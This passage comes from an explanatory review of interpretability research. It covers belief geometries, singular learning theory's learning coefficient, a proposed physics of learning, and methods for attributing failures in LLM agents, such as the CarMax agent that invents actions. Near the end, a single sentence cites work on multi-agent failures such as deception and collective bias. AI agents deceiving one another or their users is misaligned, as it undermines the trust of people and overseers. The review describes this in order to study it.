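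A linear map from the new model's activations identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process. The map matched the ideal observer's beliefs with an *R*² of 0.49. A control model, trained on text in which any direction could follow any other, scored 0.41, so most of the match came from recognising the directions rather than from learning the ring. The average activations for the eight directions gave a clearer result. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange them in a circle, the true order fitted the new model best, but it did not stand out in the control models. Jerpelea notes that this evidence is only correlational and that the hidden variable was still artificial.

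*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for such shapes in an existing model, Gemma-2-9B. Only one group of features gave evidence from both prediction and intervention that the model was tracking beliefs. It is still unknown whether language models represent things like syntactic role or style of discourse in this way.

### Why a flatter solution can win

Different settings of a network's weights can fit the data equally well. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes which of them a Bayesian learner would favour. Such a learner gives every setting of the weights a probability and updates these probabilities as data arrive. Each region of settings has a free energy *F*, and the learner favours the region where it is lowest. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, give the approximation

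*F* ≈ *nL* + λ log *n*

where *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the loss (the average error that training tries to reduce) and log is the natural logarithm. The number λ measures how tightly the data constrain the weights. If many small changes to the weights leave the loss almost the same, the solution is degenerate and λ is low.

More exactly, the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ, so λ describes how quickly that volume shrinks as ε gets smaller. For example, a network might have a single weight *w*, with its best setting at *w* = 0.

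- If the loss rises as *w*², it stays within ε for *w* between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.
- If the loss rises as *w*⁴, it stays within ε for *w* between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

With 10,000 examples, log *n* is about 9.2. The second term of the free energy is then about 4.6 for *w*² and 2.3 for *w*⁴, which gives the flatter solution an advantage of about 2.3. The same advantage follows from how far the weight can move. If ε is 1/10,000, the weight can move 0.01 either way for *w*² and 0.1 for *w*⁴. That is ten times as far, and log 10 is about 2.3.

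With enough data, a lower loss can outweigh this advantage. Suppose the *w*² solution's loss is lower by 0.001. With 1,000 examples, this difference is worth 1 unit, but the flatter solution gains 1.7 from its lower λ, so the learner settles on the flatter one. With 10,000 examples, the lower loss is worth 10 units, far more than the flatter solution gains from its λ, and the learner settles on the *w*² solution. The switch happens at about 1,900 examples. If something similar happens in neural networks, it could explain why they sometimes develop a new ability or internal structure suddenly.

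With many weights, each direction in which the loss rises as *w*² adds 1/2 to λ, and a direction that does not change the loss adds nothing. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) calculates λ for small networks that store six features in two dimensions. When such a network moves from a pentagon of features to a hexagon, its loss falls from 0.069 to 0.048. The data also determine three more parameters, so λ rises from 7 to 8.5.

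Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a language model. Lau and colleagues estimate it by sampling nearby settings of the weights, favoring those with low loss, and measuring how much the loss rises on average. If it rises little, λ is low.

### Stages of training

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked this estimate while they trained a language model with 3 million parameters. They divided the training into stages wherever the estimate briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the model. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) summarises the five stages:

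1. The model learns common pairs of tokens.
2. It learns longer common patterns, some of them with gaps.
3. Attention heads that look at the previous token begin to form.
4. Induction heads begin to form, which let the model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text.
5. The estimate shows another stage, but Hoogland and colleagues couldn't determine the main change.

Training runs with other random seeds divided into similar stages. The result is encouraging because λ is a single number with no information about token pairs or attention heads, yet most of its stages coincided with changes of this kind. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) estimates λ for each head separately. The heads' curves started out alike, then diverged in ways distinctive to each type of head.

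Estimates of λ are harder to verify for larger models. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) checked them against compression in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The weights of a model with a low λ can change more without hurting its performance, so it should tolerate having them stored less precisely. Models with higher estimates were indeed harder to compress, and when the compression method was rounding the weights, the relationship was nearly linear over much of training.

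In November 2026, Ji, Wang and Sun made the first comparison with a known circuit in a pretrained language model (*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*). The model was Pythia-1B, and the task was to choose the right closing bracket. Using interventions alone, they identified a circuit with 26 of the model's 144 components. When they removed the circuit's record of which brackets were open, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. They then measured how tightly the task constrained each component's weights at 154 points in training.

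At the end of training, estimates of λ ranked the components in much the same order as the damage from removing them, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, where nobody had identified the circuit, the correlation was only 0.16. Across training, a measure of the loss's curvature for each component tended to change when that component's importance changed, with a median correlation of 0.51. But each component's curvature correlated almost as strongly (0.50) with the typical importance of all the components. Most of the pattern was therefore a trend across the whole model, and we can learn little from it about any particular component.

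Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the usual way of estimating λ. At this scale, standard settings moved each weight by several times its normal size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples were no longer near the solution. When they kept the samples close enough to preserve the predictions, the loss was almost perfectly quadratic, and typically about 0.03% of the estimate came from anything beyond ordinary curvature. They also found no clear boundary between directions that mattered and directions that didn't, so the number of directions counted as mattering kept rising as the measurement became more sensitive.

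This weakens the case for λ in large models, because distinguishing *w*² from *w*⁴ is part of what the theory adds to older measures of curvature. The correlation with compression suggests that the usual estimates track something real, though that might not be the λ in the formula. However, in a small transformer that Hoogland and colleagues trained on regression problems, λ revealed clear stages that measures of curvature did not.

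*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) uses other measures, borrowed from physics, and reports that two of them jumped together in Pythia-1.4B between training steps 256 and 512. The result supports the idea that models change abruptly during training, but it isn't evidence for singular learning theory in particular.

### Training is not Bayesian learning

The free energy formula applies to a learner that considers every setting of the weights at once. In real training, a program adjusts one setting step by step, and it may never reach a better solution on the far side of a region with high loss. The formula is also an approximation for large *n*. Strictly, λ applies only at a minimum of the loss, and a model in the middle of training usually isn't at one.

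Hoogland and colleagues accept most of this. They used Bayesian learning as an analogy to guide their search for stages, and say that its general connection to neural network training is not yet understood. They cite the research on pentagons and hexagons, in which both Bayesian learning and ordinary training switched rapidly between solutions, with sudden changes in the estimated λ. On the question of minima, they point to earlier work in which the estimates of λ were reliable throughout training.

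This is a fair defence of λ as a measuring instrument, but a weaker one of the formula as an explanation of why a network ends up with one solution and not another. Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates, smaller batches of data and more momentum all led to lower estimates of λ in an image classifier. So training does seem to favour degenerate solutions, but how strongly it does so depends on settings that the formula does not include.

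### A proposed physics of learning

Learning mechanics starts from the training procedure. In April 2026, Simon, Kunin and colleagues proposed the name in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* for a mathematical theory of how networks learn, what they represent and how well they perform. They want the theory to follow from first principles, make testable predictions and have clearly stated limits. Like the physics of gases, it would mostly describe averages over a system rather than every part. They think such a theory is already emerging, and offer five kinds of evidence.

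| Evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| Simplified networks that researchers can solve exactly | Networks without nonlinear steps learn the strongest patterns in their data first |
| Limits that make the mathematics easier | In an infinitely wide network, internal features either stay almost fixed or adapt to the data, depending on how the network is scaled |
| Simple empirical laws | Loss falls as a power of the model's size, the amount of data and the computing power |
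| Training settings that researchers can study separately | With the right scaling, the best learning rate for a small model also suits a large one |
| Behaviour that different systems share | Image generators with different designs produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise |

One of the empirical laws is easy to derive in a simple case. Suppose the loss is ½*sw*², where *s* is its sharpness. Training subtracts the slope, *sw*, multiplied by a learning rate η, so each step changes *w* to

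(1 − η*s*)*w*

If the sharpness *s* is greater than 2/η, where η is the learning rate, every step overshoots the minimum and lands further from it than it started. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is a sharpness of 200. In real networks trained on all their data at every step, the sharpness typically climbs to about 2/η and stays there. Researchers have explained fairly well why it stops climbing, but not why it climbs. They also can't yet use the data and the network's design to predict the exponents in scaling laws for loss.

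The simplified networks are very different from language models, and decades of earlier work didn't produce a general theory. Simon and colleagues reply that researchers now have far more phenomena to study and can test ideas quickly. They agree that a theory of large language models will take a long time, but argue that theories of small pieces are useful before then. The rule for transferring learning rates is a good example. They also accept that the field needs a theory of natural data, and list it among their ten open problems.

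### From averages to one behaviour

A theory of averages may never explain a particular answer. Knowing that a model's sharpness is 200, or that its loss will fall by a certain amount with more data, doesn't help us work out why it completed the sentence about Dallas with "Austin". Knowing λ doesn't help either, since two models with the same λ could compute quite different things. Ji and colleagues say that these geometric measures can't by themselves identify the computation behind a change.

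Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities and personality to psychology. On this view, learning mechanics is too low-level to deal with meaning by itself, and should exchange results with mechanistic interpretability.

Learning mechanics could help by testing assumptions that interpretability researchers usually take for granted, such as that features are directions, that they are rarely active, or that circuits occupy identifiable parts of a network. A theory of training might show when and why each assumption holds. It might also explain how circuits form, much as evolution explains how organs came to be. Interpretability researchers, in turn, find phenomena for the theory to explain. Their discoveries of induction heads and of networks that do arithmetic with angles have already led to mathematical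 work on why training produces them. Simon and colleagues think researchers in singular learning theory are pursuing the same goal with different tools.

This division of labour is reasonable, but it leaves the hardest step to others. Biologists didn't learn from physics which organs to expect, and a theory of training might likewise constrain what circuits can look like without showing which ones a model has. Simon and colleagues list a formal definition of features as another open problem, so the theory can't yet provide the units that interpretability needs.

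Measures that apply to parts of a model, or to particular kinds of text, could narrow the gap. One of these, susceptibility, measures how a component responds to a small change in the mix of data. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) uses susceptibilities to find 510 interpretable clusters of patterns in Pythia-14M, 50.8% of which matched features from sparse autoencoders. The clusters stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Patterning* (2026) proposes using susceptibilities in reverse, to choose training data that will produce a desired internal structure.

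But measures of individual parts may still fail to predict the parts' combined effect. In Ji and colleagues' bracket circuit, the eight attention heads in the first layer could partly replace one another. The sum of their curvatures had a correlation of 0.71 with the sum of the effects of removing each head alone, but only 0.03 with the effect of removing all eight together.

Computational mechanics comes closest to explaining particular behaviour, because it predicts what a network should represent after each sequence of tokens. Jerpelea has suggested how to test it on an ordinary language model. Researchers would pick a hidden variable, such as a syntactic one, estimate from the training text how it changes from word to word, and predict the shape of the model's representation before looking for it. So far, researchers have made such predictions successfully only for data they generated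 themselves.

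## Explaining agents and other systems built from several parts

The proposals so far mostly explain networks, but many networks now run inside agents. These agents plan, use tools such as a web browser, remember earlier steps and sometimes share work with other models. When an agent fails, the cause may be the model, the software around it or their interaction.

### A car search that failed

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a used-car dealer. At each step, software turned the web page into a list of possible actions, such as clicking a particular link, and put the list in the model's prompt with the task, a summary of the page and up to three earlier steps. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was supposed to pick an action from the list, but it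 tried to type into a search box that wasn't on it. Clicking the "Shop" link would have been a valid choice.

Suppose we could explain each part of this system separately.

| Part | What we might learn |
|---|---|
| Software that reads the page | Which elements it found, and why no search box was among them |
| Memory | Which earlier steps it added to the prompt |
| Model | Which parts of the prompt made it favour a search box |
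| Browser | Nothing on the page matched the action, so nothing happened |

Even if all of this were correct, we still wouldn't know why the task failed. Perhaps the model failed to use a list that had everything it needed. Perhaps the page did have a search box and the software missed it, in which case the model's guess was reasonable. Or an earlier click might have led to a page from which the agent could never have found the car. To tell which explanation is right, we need to know whether the agent would have succeeded if one part had behaved differently, and we can't learn that by examining any part alone.

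### From the model to the system

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the study of models, and they accept that its explanations may not apply to the systems built around those models. A language model only assigns probabilities to possible next tokens. Even the rule for choosing one of those tokens is part of the system, and only systems act in the world.

They think the gap is largest in three kinds of system. The first runs a model many times and combines the results, so explaining one run doesn't explain how the system reaches its answer. In the second, a feature in the model may only point to something elsewhere. If a feature means "check my notes", we also have to read the notes. The third is a group of agents. It may behave like a flock of birds or a market, which is hard to understand by studying its members one at a time.

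Simple computer simulations reproduce flocking from a few rules about how each bird responds to its neighbours, which makes the flock a less discouraging example. The main thing missing from a study of one bird is its neighbours. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can also imagine causal explanations of whole AI systems, and think researchers have concentrated on models largely for historical reasons.

In January 2026, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, made a stronger claim. They argue that we can't explain an agent's failures by collecting explanations of its parts, for three reasons:

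- The explanations have incompatible forms. A heatmap marks pixels, attention weights mark words and a log lists actions, so it is hard to compare the harm done by a misread image with the harm done by a badly chosen tool.
- Failures spread over many steps. An error in perception at step *t* might limit the agent's reasoning at *t* + 2, affect its choice of tool at *t* + 4 and cause a visible failure only at *t* + 7.
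- Many processes run at once. A system that serves several users may produce thousands of partial explanations for overlapping tasks, and it can be unclear whether the agent chose badly or two tasks competed for the same resource.

They also argue that Shapley values can't divide the blame, because the method depends on comparing a system with and without each part, and an agent without perception can't do anything. The formula still gives an answer, but not a useful one. If a system needs all five of its parts to succeed, each part scores 1/5, no matter which is most likely to fail.

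Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents have emergent failures, which can't be explained by combining separate explanations of each agent's parts. They want new frameworks that trace causes through time, and would judge them by whether they help people predict, prevent and diagnose failures. They propose this as a research agenda and don't test the claim about emergence experimentally.

### Whether complete traces would be enough

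One could reply that very little in such a system has to stay hidden, since software can record every prompt, output and tool result. With a complete record of a run and the ability to rerun any step, investigators might not need a new kind of explanation.

Suppose two scheduling assistants each follow a sensible rule of moving the meeting whenever the other changes its calendar. One change triggers another, and the meeting moves forever. This failure is emergent in a weak sense, because we couldn't find it by studying either assistant alone, but anyone who read their messages would see the loop. We need to know how the parts connect as well as how each one works, and a trace can show us the connections. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) similarly warns that what works for one agent may not work when several interact.

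Rerunning the system also lets us measure different kinds of parts on a common scale. The CarMax agent might succeed in 10 of 100 reruns with no changes, in 15 if the software lists more of the page's elements, and in 60 if we replace the invented action with a click on "Shop". The effects would be 5 and 50 percentage points, which we can compare even though one change is to a program and the other is to a model's choice. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a similar method, which samples a new version of one step and measures how the chance of each outcome changes. It uses Shapley values for steps that interact. Its tests used artificial cases with known causes.

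Complete traces help AI investigators a lot in diagnosing real failures, but the investigators still make many errors. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems. Experts marked the component responsible for each failure and the decisive step, and AI investigators then tried to identify both.

| Evidence available | Right component | Right step |
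|---|---|---|
| Outputs of each step | 54% | 17% |
| Complete trace | 66% | 30% |
| Complete trace, with the option to rerun the system | 67% | 33% |

The investigators also knew the correct answer to each task. Without it they did worse, even with complete traces.

Part of the difficulty is deciding which step is decisive. Chen and colleagues define it as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, misses the error, Chen and colleagues blame the second agent, because until then the system could have recovered. This definition is reasonable, but applying it requires knowing each agent's job as well as what caused what. The experts didn't always agree on the step either. Before they discussed the cases, their agreement was 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

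More capable models still often fail to find the step that caused a failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). The models found the right step in just over half of the short transcripts and 36% of the long ones. These transcripts omit the agents' inputs, and Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of the benchmark's cases are too incomplete for developers to diagnose reliably.

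Zheng and colleagues also examined the activations of smaller models as they processed the transcripts. A linear probe on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model identified the failing step in 48% of the short transcripts, while the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the probe was trained on labelled failures. But the accuracy of the model's answers rose to 30% when the researchers connected attention heads that focused on the failing step to heads that helped write the answer.

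Investigators can also test a suspected cause directly. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues for running the alternative instead of only imagining it. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step and reruns what follows to see whether the run then succeeds. *DoVer* (2025) takes a similar approach and reports rescuing 18% to 28% of failed runs on general assistant tasks and 49% on maths problems. A successful repair is good evidence that the step affected the outcome, but not that the step was the original mistake. A hint late in a run might rescue an agent that went wrong much earlier.

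On this evidence, Zhu and colleagues are right that explaining each part separately is not enough, but the failures don't seem to be irreducible. Investigators can make progress if they also know how the parts are connected and can test alternatives.

Long runs would still be hard to explain, even with good explanations of each step. Suppose a run has 20 steps, and we explain each one correctly 95% of the time. If our mistakes are independent, the chance that the whole chain is correct is

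0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or about 36%. To get the whole chain right 95% of the time, we would need to explain each step correctly about 99.7% of the time.

Independence is a strong assumption, because we would probably use the same method on the same model at every step, and it could fail each time for the same reason. If the 20 explanations were always right or wrong together, the chain would be correct 95% of the time. At the other extreme, every run might contain exactly one mistake, equally likely to be at any step. Each step would still have a 95% chance of being right, but no chain would ever be correct. So we can infer little about the chain's accuracy from the accuracy of single steps unless we also know how the mistakes are related. Some steps may also not matter to the failure. If only three do, and mistakes are independent, the chance that all three explanations are right is 0.95³, or about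 86%.

### Six rules and an explanation packet

Few people have time to read every trace, so researchers have tried to summarise them. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared feature attribution with an AI judge that checks traces against a set of rules.

They began with ordinary classifiers that decided whether a job advert was for an IT job. When they altered the data slightly, the ranking of the most important words stayed fairly stable for a simple classifier (a correlation of 0.86) and less so for a small neural network (0.61). This shows that the importance scores can be consistent, but not that they are correct.

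Next, they ran agents on 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 web research tasks. GPT-5 identified which of six rules the agent had broken in each trace, with no label showing whether the agent had succeeded. On the airline tasks, losing track of the situation was the problem most strongly associated with failure.

| Problem | Share of failed runs | Share of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lost track of the situation | 53% | 19% |
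| Actions didn't fit the goal | 63% | 42% |
| Didn't follow a coherent plan | 21% | 13% |
| Didn't notice or recover from errors | 68% | 68% |
| Chose unsuitable tools | 26% | 29% |
| Used tools incorrectly | 32% | 45% |

Agents that lost track succeeded in 37.5% of runs, compared with 73.5% for the others. With only 50 runs and six rules, some of that gap may be luck. The percentages also imply 31 successes and 19 failures, but elsewhere the paper reports 28 and 22.

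We can conclude much less from the web tasks, because only two of the 33 runs succeeded. Unsuitable tools appeared in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success. But if we picked two of the 33 runs at random, there would be about a 29% chance that neither had this problem.

To include attribution in the comparison, Chaduvula and colleagues trained a simple model to predict the outcome of an airline run from the six rules, then calculated each rule's Shapley value. The most influential rules were about fitting the goal, tracking the situation and using tools correctly. These scores show which rules help predict the outcome across many runs, but not what went wrong in a particular run. They conclude that people need explanations based on traces to locate failures.

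The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison was uneven. The judge read whole traces, while the attribution method received six yes-or-no answers about each one. The experiment also had no independent record of where each run went wrong, so it can't show how often the judge was right. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that their results are mainly correlational.

They also propose a standard format, the Minimal Explanation Packet, with three parts. For the CarMax task, it might contain:

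- the explanation, such as "the agent tried to use a search box that wasn't on its list";
- the evidence and context, including the task, the list, the earlier steps and the browser's response;
- signs of reliability, such as which rules the agent broke and whether it does the same thing in a rerun.

Like Zhong's GFGE, the packet is a format for explanations, not a theory of when they are correct. It would help readers catch a wrong explanation because it includes the evidence. But it has no rule for combining packets from different steps or agents.

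### Inside the model that invented the search box

A trace of the CarMax task shows that the model chose a search box, but not why. To find out why, Aghzal and colleagues applied standard mechanistic methods to 2,071 actions from 300 runs on live websites. The model had invented 32.6% of these actions rather than choosing them from the list.

A linear probe could partly predict whether the model would invent an action before it wrote anything. Given one invented action and one valid one, the probe ranked them correctly about 80% of the time. In the model's later layers, words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore" became prominent when it was about to name an invented element. The model seems to have settled on a plan that would suit many websites without checking that it suited this one.

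Steering the model along a probe's direction corrected up to 85% of invented actions, but it also turned 7% of valid actions into invented ones. At those rates, invented actions would fall from 326 to about 96 per 1,000, and steering would have introduced roughly half of those 96. Steering was much less effective when the prompt presented the actions as a numbered list instead of structured data, so the direction had apparently captured something about the format as well as the tendency to invent actions.

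Their other methods revealed less about the cause:

- Changing the strength of selected groups of components corrected at most 8.9% of the invented actions.
- Corrupting the list of actions showed that the list influenced the choice, but not which of its properties mattered. In half of the valid steps, the model had used the same element before and could recover it from its history.
- Removing the valid action that the model had chosen made it invent one only 38% of the time. By the next step, the original and altered runs chose the same action in only 28% of cases, so it no longer made sense to compare them.
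- A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text found no features with a clear connection to the inventions.

Aghzal and colleagues could therefore predict many of the invented actions and prevent most of them, but could explain them only in part. They studied one component, a fairly small model, mostly one step at a time, and still couldn't fully explain its choices. This matters for the argument about emergence, because Zhu and colleagues think the main challenge is to understand the integrated system rather than its individual components. If the goal were only to stop invented actions, a short program could reject any action that wasn't on the list.

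*Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes using mechanistic methods on groups of agents to show how the information they exchange produces failures such as deception and collective bias. This would presumably be even harder than explaining a single agent. Aghzal and colleagues think the field first needs benchmarks in which researchers know what triggered each failure, and sparse autoencoders trained on agents' runs.

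### Explanation across the workflow

Other researchers have tried to cover more of the process around a model. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) proposes Holistic XAI, which has six components: the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process, the model's output, the model's quality, and the channel through which people receive explanations. The paper finds that most XAI research covers only the output. A doctor who asks why a model flagged a patient, for instance, might also want to know whether the training data included similar patients.

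Paterakis and colleagues wrote a bank of 112 questions to cover the needs of data scientists, analysts and subject experts. An AI agent would choose suitable methods and word the answers so that each person could understand them.

Holistic XAI combines a taxonomy with a design for a tool. It could help developers notice that they have explained a model's predictions but not its data. It is not a theory of whole systems, because sorting explanations by stage doesn't show whether they are correct or how one stage affected the next. Its stages are also those of building and using a predictive model, which differ from the steps in an agent's run.

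*X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more conventional engineering design for software that delivers explanations. The design separates the user interface, the explanation methods, the models, the data, and the coordination and governance of the whole. It aims to keep the software fast, able to serve many users, easy to adapt and traceable. For example, if an auditor questions an old explanation, the software should be able to identify the model version, data and settings that produced it. Similar records could help with overlapping tasks, one of the problems Zhu and colleagues raise.

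Labarta and colleagues demonstrate the X-SYS design with SemanticLens, a system for exploring image models. In one case, a model misdiagnosed a melanoma because the word "regular" had been added to the image. A user could find and suppress a component that responded to the text, then see the diagnosis change back to melanoma. X-SYS makes experiments like this quick and repeatable, but the explanation still comes from existing interpretability methods. Labarta and colleagues say they haven't shown that the design works for other systems or helps the people who build such software.

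Evaluation is also a weakness in research on systems that explain themselves. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) reviewed 105 studies and found that most approaches were still conceptual, with few practical implementations and no standard way to evaluate them.
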